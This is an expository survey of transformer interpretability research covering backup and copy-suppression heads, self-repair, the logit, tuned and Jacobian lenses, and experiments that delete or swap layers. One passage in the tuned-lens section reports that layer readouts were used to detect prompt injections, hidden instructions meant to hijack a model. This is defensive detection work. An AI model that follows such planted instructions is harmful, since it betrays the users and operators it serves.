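| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignores the early output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| erases 70% of it | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| acts as a backup | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| relays the signal | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Attribution gives the early component the same share in every row. Ablation alone doesn't distinguish the eraser from the backup, although the original logit is only 0.3 with the eraser and 1 with the backup. A head's direct effect also depends on where it writes. A head that writes at the second "John" has no direct effect on the next word after "to", because its output can reach the "to" position only through another head.

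### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared the fall in the top token's logit with the layer's attribution. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the attribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least as much, since later layers also lose an input.

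In the examples in "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023), a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and after the removal they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

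In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. For some heads, the attribution barely predicted the effect of removing the head, and sometimes the model did better without it. The final normalization and a few MLP neurons each account for part of the repair. In Llama 7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

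### A head that suppresses copying

In the name task, head 10.7 seems to work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why by looking at ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the logit of "love" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that logit, which makes "war" more likely.

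The weights fit this account, since for 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. When the researchers kept only the suppression mechanism and averaged away everything else the head does, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head's negative attribution in the name task is therefore a side effect of a mechanism that is useful elsewhere.

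Copy suppression also causes self-repair, because without the name movers there is less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when a name mover has already copied it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more.

When a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, the same two heads supply almost 70% of all the contributions against the prompt's version, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They may only be suppressing a word that appears in the prompt, even though a table of attributions would list them as heads that support the fact.

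### Do backups switch on?

"Backup" suggests a reserve that waits for something to fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components respond to the same signal all the time. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activation in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component, or one direction that it writes, contributed:

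E(λ) = own + γ λ

Here "own" means the contribution that remains when the neurons carry no signal either way. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the values in between well. A component that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

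This also explains how a head can appear inactive. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the head contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 when the signal is absent. The rule holds only between the two natural values, and the response levels off beyond them. Within that range, self-repair is more orderly than Rushing and Nanda expected. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a borrowed activation corresponds to different values of λ, so two ablations of the same component may remove different amounts of signal.

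Attributions from an intact model are bad at finding backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The best score from the intact model ranked a backup head above another head 66.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grew when the name movers were removed raised this to 94.1%. Comparing each head's direct attribution before and after the removal reached 97.1%, but this requires knowing which two names to compare.

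Self-repair can also occur without ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it after rounding the weights of some heads in a Pythia model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The paper also reports that when ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, later components made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Components other than the copy-suppression heads contributed 0.51 of those 0.97 logits.

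### Large shares that cancel

Attribution can also overstate a component's importance. In the four-layer model where third-layer heads erase a first-layer head's output, Janiak and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between the attributions of the first-layer head and the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

The researchers then looked for prompts on which the early head's attribution would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the early head gets a sizeable share of the lead of "bottom" over "top". That share stayed about the same when they fed the head unrelated text, whereas the shares of four heads with the largest attributions changed greatly under the same test. The early head writes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so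 it can't be using the sentence to find the answer.

Similar cancellation may be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. GPT-2, which much of this research relies on, was one of the two exceptions.

### Estimating the indirect part

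One can estimate indirect effects with derivatives instead of removing components one by one. Let v be a direction that a layer writes, and let J_k be the Jacobian of a later attention or MLP layer, which says how a small change in its input changes its output. A small step along v then changes the logits by approximately

W_U (Id + J_n) … (Id + J_2)(Id + J_1) v

where the final normalization again stays fixed. Multiplying out gives one term for each route through the later layers. Direct logit attribution keeps only W_U v, the route that bypasses them all.

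Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, tested whether the other terms help to explain sparse-autoencoder features. They predicted the 25 tokens that each feature promotes most, then strengthened the feature and checked which tokens rose most in the model's ranking:

| Correct among the 25 | Direct term only | All terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
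| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Including indirect effects helped in every model, and relatively more for features far from the output, but both methods still missed most of the promoted tokens. A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and strengthening a feature may be a large change.

Attribution patching, despite its name, also estimates total effects. It uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing each component's output, and it covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with actual replacement in Llama 3.1 70B. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Attribution patching is therefore good for finding the most important heads but much less reliable for ranking the rest.

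### What an attribution allows us to say

If a head has an attribution of 1.2, it wrote a vector that favoured one token over another by 1.2 logits on this text. Removing the head would not necessarily shrink the model's preference for that token by 1.2. The attributions add up to the full logit whether or not an explanation is right, so their sum isn't evidence for the explanation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls its own exact decomposition an accounting identity for this reason. When that paper's circuit of 189 heads ran alone, it favoured the correct label by 0.89 logits, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, because some of the late heads outside the circuit had been reducing that margin.

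Stronger claims need other tests:

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The head responds to this text | Feed the head another text and see whether its attribution changes |
| The model relies on the head | Replace the head's output and let all later components respond |
| The head works through a particular later head | Patch only the path between them |
| No other head can do the same job | Remove the head, then compute the other heads' attributions again |

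The replacement for a head's output should normally come from similar texts, because the head may never produce zero and later components may rely on its average output. Results can also depend on how the code removes the head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared removing a head before the output matrix with a naive method that doesn't. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated, and they shared none of their top five heads. The paper recommends using a continuous measure such as log-probability and comparing the head with similar heads on texts that weren't used to choose the head.

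Attribution can be better than patching for finding a head. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts whose examples contradict one another. Patching clean activations into the heads that detect the contradiction removes the contradiction itself, so these heads look as if they resolve it. The paper therefore used attribution to find the heads that push towards an answer given the conflicting evidence.

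*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines attribution and ablation to study a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Attribution suggested that certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular part of the grid. When the researchers replaced the output of a head responsible for rows 7 to 9 with its average, the logits of illegal digits there rose by 1.69, whereas they fell by 0.22 in the control comparison.

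## What can be read from the residual stream between layers?

Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the unembedding matrix W_U. The same multiplication works on the whole residual stream partway through the model, turning a vector of thousands of numbers into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Researchers call a method that does this a lens. The logit lens unembeds the vector as it is, the tuned lens first applies a map fitted to the model's final predictions, and the Jacobian lens first applies an average derivative.

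### The logit lens

Let x^ℓ be the stream vector at some position after layer ℓ. The final vector is x^ℓ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero and finishes as the model would:

LogitLens(x^ℓ) = softmax(W_U LN(x^ℓ))

where LN is the final normalization. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 dimensions. On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the top tokens in the middle layers were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". At most positions, the model's final choice was already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers, though this alone doesn't settle whether the layers refine a single guess.

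GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the logit lens roughly returns the input token when applied to the bare embedding. The input token disappeared from the top of the ranking almost at once, and after one layer the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. This fits Chang and Bergen's finding that the first layer rotates the stream sharply towards the prediction. The model can still copy the input token, so some trace of it remains. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", "plasma" stayed fairly high in the ranking at its first occurrence. Where the model had to predict the repeat, "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers.

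The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could compute the same function while also rotating the stream at each layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Skip connections keep the stream in the same coordinates unless a layer changes them, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one.

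The lens does much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a version that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token.

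They also measured the lens's bias. Average the probability that the lens gives each token v over a large body of text, call it q_ℓ(v), and let p(v) be the same average for the model's final output. The bias is the KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

bias = Σ_v p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

A lens has zero bias if its errors cancel across texts, even if it is wrong about individual ones. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. This means the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, a change in the ranking between two layers may come mostly from the lens rather than the text.

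### Representational drift and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues give two explanations for the logit lens's errors. First, the logit lens leaves out the vector that later layers add, which may be far from zero on average. Second, the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths, which is called representational drift. To look for drift, they compared the stream's covariance matrices, which record how its coordinates vary together, at different layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier coordinates that dominate these matrices. With the outliers removed, the matrices become steadily less alike as the distance between layers grows. This evidence for drift is indirect because a covariance matrix doesn't show what the variation means.

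The tuned lens corrects for both problems with one matrix and one constant vector per layer:

TunedLens(x^ℓ) = softmax(W_U LN(A_ℓ x^ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model stays fixed. Fitting every layer took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it had much less bias.

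To see how fast the representation changes across layers, Belrose and colleagues applied one layer's map to the stream at another layer and measured the rise in loss, which they call the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small between neighbouring layers and larger between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). It was also larger when they moved a map from a layer with the outlier coordinates to a layer without them than when they moved one the other way. Fine-tuning seems to change the representation little. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

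A fitted map may rely on information that correlates with the output but that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output when the component along them was replaced with its average. They then made the same replacements inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the stream's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The predictions of the lens and the model tended to change in the same way, more so in later layers and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

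The tuned lens reads directions that the output depends on. But it is trained to give the final answer as early as possible, so its top-ranked answer may be one the model has not computed yet.

The readouts can still be useful as data. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of readouts across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a standard detector that uses only the middle layer's vectors did equally well on those five. The tuned lens clearly beat that detector on only one of the nine tasks.

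### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the fitted map with a derivative. The Jacobian ∂x^final_t′ / ∂x^ℓ_t is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position t on the final stream at position t′. The lens averages it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x^final_t′ / ∂x^ℓ_t over prompts, positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

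JacobianLens(x^ℓ) = softmax(W_U LN(J_ℓ x^ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this lens is the logit lens. J_ℓ is an average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, with one matrix per layer. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token, the direction in the stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model, J_ℓ uses the derivative of the next-to-last layer's stream, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

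A small example shows how the three lenses can disagree. Let the stream have three coordinates. W_U reads the second as the logit of "Mars" and the third as the logit of "red", and ignores the first. At layer ℓ, the first coordinate is 1 in texts that refer to Mars and 0 in all others, and the other two are 0. The later layers copy the first coordinate into the second, and add 3 to the third whenever the first is above 0.5. Without normalization, a text that refers to Mars gives these logits:

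| Readout at layer ℓ | "Mars" | "red" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 |
| Model's final output | 1 | 3 |

The logit lens detects nothing because the information isn't yet in the coordinates that W_U reads. The tuned lens fits a slope of 3 for "red" because the first coordinate is always 0 or 1 in its training data, and "red" follows whenever it is 1. The Jacobian lens assigns "red" a value of 0 because a small change around 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold at 0.5. It correctly shows that layer ℓ holds "Mars" and not yet "red", but the derivative doesn't show that setting the first coordinate to 0 would eliminate "red".

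### Finding the step between question and answer

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a word that is not in the prompt and is not the answer. The sets cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelt words, and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The score is how often this unstated word appears among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, combined over a range of k.

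The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the two-step questions and the unnamed concepts, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on the couplets and the unnamed concepts. The readout positions for those two sets are a line break and a full stop, where the next token gives little clue to the missing word. However, the score counts a hit at any layer and doesn't penalize a lens for surrounding the right word with irrelevant ones.

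The three lenses gave different results on a question about the colour of a planet. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" in some of its rankings but below likely outputs. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer.

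They also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they removed the stream's component along the missing word's lens vector, the output on two-step questions changed about twice as much for the Jacobian lens as for the other two. They then swapped concepts. If v_s and v_t are the lens vectors for the original and the substitute, and V = [v_s v_t], the procedure is:

1. Compute c = V⁺ x, the amounts of v_s and v_t that best reproduce x. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the least-squares solution.
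2. Exchange the two entries of c to get c′.
3. Replace x with x + V(c′ − c), which leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the residual stream changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked substantially less often.

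Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6". This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work simply because the vector for "spider" contains some "8", since both swaps should then take effect in the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues also represented each missing concept without a lens, by averaging the stream over other prompts that imply it. Combinations of 25 Jacobian-lens vectors accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance of these averages, yet swapping just that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values.

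This is good evidence that the model computes its answers using directions close to the ones the lens finds, at least on questions of this kind. Swaps are less reliable in general. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country, month, animal or number in 16 kinds of question, and only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

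### Why the Jacobian lens predicts badly

The order of the lenses is nearly reversed when they are judged on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The Jacobian lens averages effects on all later positions, not just the next one, and it is not fitted to the output distribution. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best show the steps leading to it.

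They also found a problem with the tuned lens's good scores. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its matrix is close to the identity, and without the constant b_ℓ its readouts almost match the logit lens's. Its advantage in those layers therefore comes from b_ℓ, which favors the same tokens for every text.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting the following few tokens, even though it is built from effects on later positions. These results show that the Jacobian lens doesn't improve on the logit lens for every purpose or every model, though the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test didn't look for intermediate steps, so it doesn't contradict the findings on two-step questions. Several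 of the original experiments have also worked on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a Jacobian lens fitted to only 25 prompts.

In the GPT-2 test, leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank of the right token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The very large stream vectors at the start of a text may explain the improvement. Even with those positions left out, the logit lens ranked the right token far higher.

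### What survives the averaging

An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the final stream's response to a small step along v. Averaging that response over later positions leaves a fraction ρ_τ of it, the lag coherence. Averaging the result over texts leaves a fraction ρ_c of that, the context coherence. Suppose a step along v always moves the final stream by 1, in one direction in three quarters of texts and in the opposite direction in the rest. Then ρ_c is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With an even split, ρ_c is 0 and the lens misses v, even if v has a large effect in every text.

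The lens therefore favours information that has a strong effect, keeps the same effect over many positions and works the same way in different texts. The topic of a document is a plausible example. Grammatical details that change from word to word are likely to average out. None of the three factors depends on how much the stream varies along v. This fits another finding by Gurnee and colleagues, that about 25 lens vectors were active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers and together explained less than 10% of the stream's variance.

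In four open models, the leading directions of J_ℓ were more coherent than random ones, as the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by several hidden variables, whose persistence and rate of change they controlled. The lens ranked these variables in the predicted order with few exceptions, though the results were noisier when the researchers varied context coherence. They also propose a family of lenses that pick out information changing at a chosen rate ω by multiplying the response at distance τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. So far they have shown that these lenses work only in the two-layer models.

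The theory also addresses the difference between the Jacobian and tuned lenses. If stream vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative would equal the slope of a least-squares fit, by Stein's lemma. In the Mars example, if the first coordinate followed a bell curve, it would often fall close to the threshold, and the average derivative would then include "red". Ostrow and colleagues reject this as an explanation of the Jacobian lens because real stream vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates much larger than the rest.

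### Early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers contain nothing that corresponds to words or whether they do and the lens can't read it.

A variant called the R-lens suggests that the problem comes at least partly from the lens. It computes the same average but treats some nonlinear quantities as constants when taking derivatives, including the normalization scale and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's activation function. Where a gated neuron multiplies two results, each branch gets half the credit. These changes reduce the errors that build up as the derivative passes back through many layers.

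For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so only at layer 14. The R-lens did no better in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens's directions for the unstated intermediate word, such as "Japan", reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions did. Early layers can therefore contain readable words that affect the answer, even where the Jacobian lens shows only noise.

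### Readable and used are different things

A word in a readout shows that the stream contains information from which the lens can produce that word, but not that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later component reads. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the model may have another copy.

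Gurnee and colleagues found a case where a readable word has no effect on some tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian-lens readouts about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish even with the swap.

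A model can also have information that doesn't appear in a readout, so the absence of a word is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the readouts. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

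The Jacobian lens misses some concepts because they have no single token. It can show "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with vectors for about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they averaged the stream just before the word would appear in passages written to lead up to it, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for how the stream normally varies. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the names did not.

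The choice of reference vectors can matter as much as the choice of map. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 models that take both images and text. The logit lens gave an understandable description for 24% of the stream vectors for image patches, while comparing each vector with stored stream vectors from about three million image captions gave one for 68%. For a patch showing a building, the closest match was the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. An AI model judged the descriptions, and it agreed substantially with human raters. Most of these vectors had looked meaningless through the logit lens because it compares them only with the directions that W_U uses for output tokens.

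## Do layers refine one guess, or build on each other?

When we use a lens to read a model's prediction after each layer, the prediction often seems to improve a little each time, as if the layers were correcting a single estimate. But an induction head can't work until an earlier head has copied information about each token to the next position, so at least some layers depend on earlier ones. Removing or reordering layers is one way to find out how common this dependence is. Researchers tried this first on highway networks, then on ResNets, and later on transformers.

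### A collection of short paths

Each block of a residual network computes x ← x + f(x). Two blocks give

x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_0 + f_1(x_0))

Information can go through a block or around it, so n blocks offer 2^n paths. A path through exactly k blocks corresponds to a choice of k blocks out of n. If C(n, k) is the number of such choices, the share of paths with length k is

C(n, k) / 2^n

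Path lengths follow a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, where n is the number of blocks. With 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27 of them, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested a trained ResNet with 54 blocks. Deleting any one block hardly changed its accuracy, unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The ResNet's error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of blocks.

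Deleting blocks mostly removes long paths. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, k) / C(n, k) of the paths that pass through k blocks. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain, but only 0.04% of the paths through 27 blocks do.

Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient, the signal that drives training, flows back along paths of each length. They sent the gradient through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that nearly all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

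That multiplication does not account for gradients from different paths, which may cancel. A second experiment avoids this problem by training a new network with only 23 random blocks at each step, which keeps the paths short. The network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block nearly matched a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters.

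### Why "ensemble" is disputed

An ensemble usually combines the outputs of several separately trained models. The paths through a ResNet share weights, because each block lies on half of the paths, and training adjusts them all together.

The paper's NIPS reviews (2016) raise this objection and a mathematical one. The output splits into 2^n terms only if the blocks are linear, because otherwise f_2(x_0 + f_1(x_0)) doesn't equal f_2(x_0) + f_2(f_1(x_0)). A nonlinear network's output has n + 1 terms, the input and one output per block. The gradient does split into 2^n terms, and so does the output of an attention-only transformer with frozen patterns. But even in that transformer, the paths depend on one another because each head belongs to many of them, as Dong and colleagues note.

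One reviewer also suggested that deleting a block does so little harm because each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the outputs. This simpler explanation doesn't require the network to be an ensemble, and it matters for language models too.

### What attention does without skip connections

Dong and colleagues' proof that pure attention makes all positions alike relies on a feedback loop. If the vectors at all positions are already similar, every destination attends in nearly the same way and receives nearly the same average. The next layer starts from vectors that are even more alike. Let r measure how far the vectors are from identical. When the constant in the bound is 1, r after each layer is at most the cube of its previous value, so an r of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and a hundred-millionth after three.

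Disabling the skip connections and MLP layers in three transformer architectures caused the same rapid collapse in the differences between positions, both before and after training. With skip connections, the path around every layer always preserves these differences. MLP layers can slow the collapse, but layer normalization doesn't prevent it.

Dong and colleagues infer that transformers rely heavily on short paths, but the theorem doesn't quite establish this. In a model with skip connections, each head computes its attention pattern from the whole residual stream, which hasn't collapsed, so the feedback loop is missing even on long paths. Their upper bound for that case is too loose to be useful.

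### A running estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks all estimate the same features. If a_k is a feature's value after block k and A is the value it is approaching, the estimate should be right on average from the start:

E[a_k − A] = 0

Later blocks then only reduce the error. In a 50-layer ResNet, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence of refinement. If A is the group's final output, the spread would also shrink if every block added something unrelated, because fewer additions remain after each block.

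Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, described refinement in terms of the loss L. If each block's output F_j is small, then approximately

L(x_final) = L(x_i) + Σ_j F_j · ∂L/∂x_j

where the sum runs over the blocks after x_i. Training lowers the loss, so it favours outputs that point against the gradient, as if each block took a step downhill. In their ResNets, the outputs did point against the gradient on average, most strongly in later blocks. In two of the designs, the first few blocks instead changed the representation a great deal, and deleting them was disastrous.

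Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which is far more than random vectors would give but still means that most of each update is perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient is computed back through the later layers, as in ordinary training, a layer can also produce a negative cosine by writing something that a later layer needs, without refining a guess.

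### Skipping, swapping and repeating

| Change | Many short paths | Running estimate | Chain of dependent steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip a layer | mild harm, since many short paths remain | mild harm, since the next layer gets a rougher estimate | severe harm, since later steps lack their input |
| Swap two neighbours | mild harm, since only the quarter of paths through both change | mild harm, since both do similar work | severe harm, since a step runs before its input exists |
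| Repeat a layer | unclear, since training never used the new paths | little harm and perhaps a better estimate | harm, or no benefit |

Skipping and swapping can therefore count against a strict chain, but they don't distinguish well between short paths and a running estimate.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when the changes were away from the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer, which they regard as an extension of the embedding, was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2.

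In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. A linear approximation shows why. Suppose two layers multiply a small change in the stream by Id + R_1 and then Id + R_2. Together they give

(Id + R_2)(Id + R_1) = Id + R_1 + R_2 + R_2 R_1

Deleting layer 1 removes the terms R_1 and R_2 R_1. Swapping the layers only replaces R_2 R_1 with R_1 R_2. If both matrices scale vectors by about 0.1, deleting layer 1 changes the output by about 0.1 times the input's length, while swapping the layers changes it by at most about 0.02 times that length.

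Two layers can therefore be easy to swap even if they do different things. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested for this by comparing swaps with replacements, in which a copy of one layer takes another's place. In GPT-2 medium, replacing a layer with its neighbour changed the output distribution by less than 0.1 nats for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the average change was 1.1 nats, counting the worse direction for each pair. Swapping never did more harm than replacing in any model tested, and in Pythia the gap between them grew during training. GPT-2 medium's middle layers thus look like similar refinement steps, while Qwen's look more like layers that do different jobs but can still be swapped.

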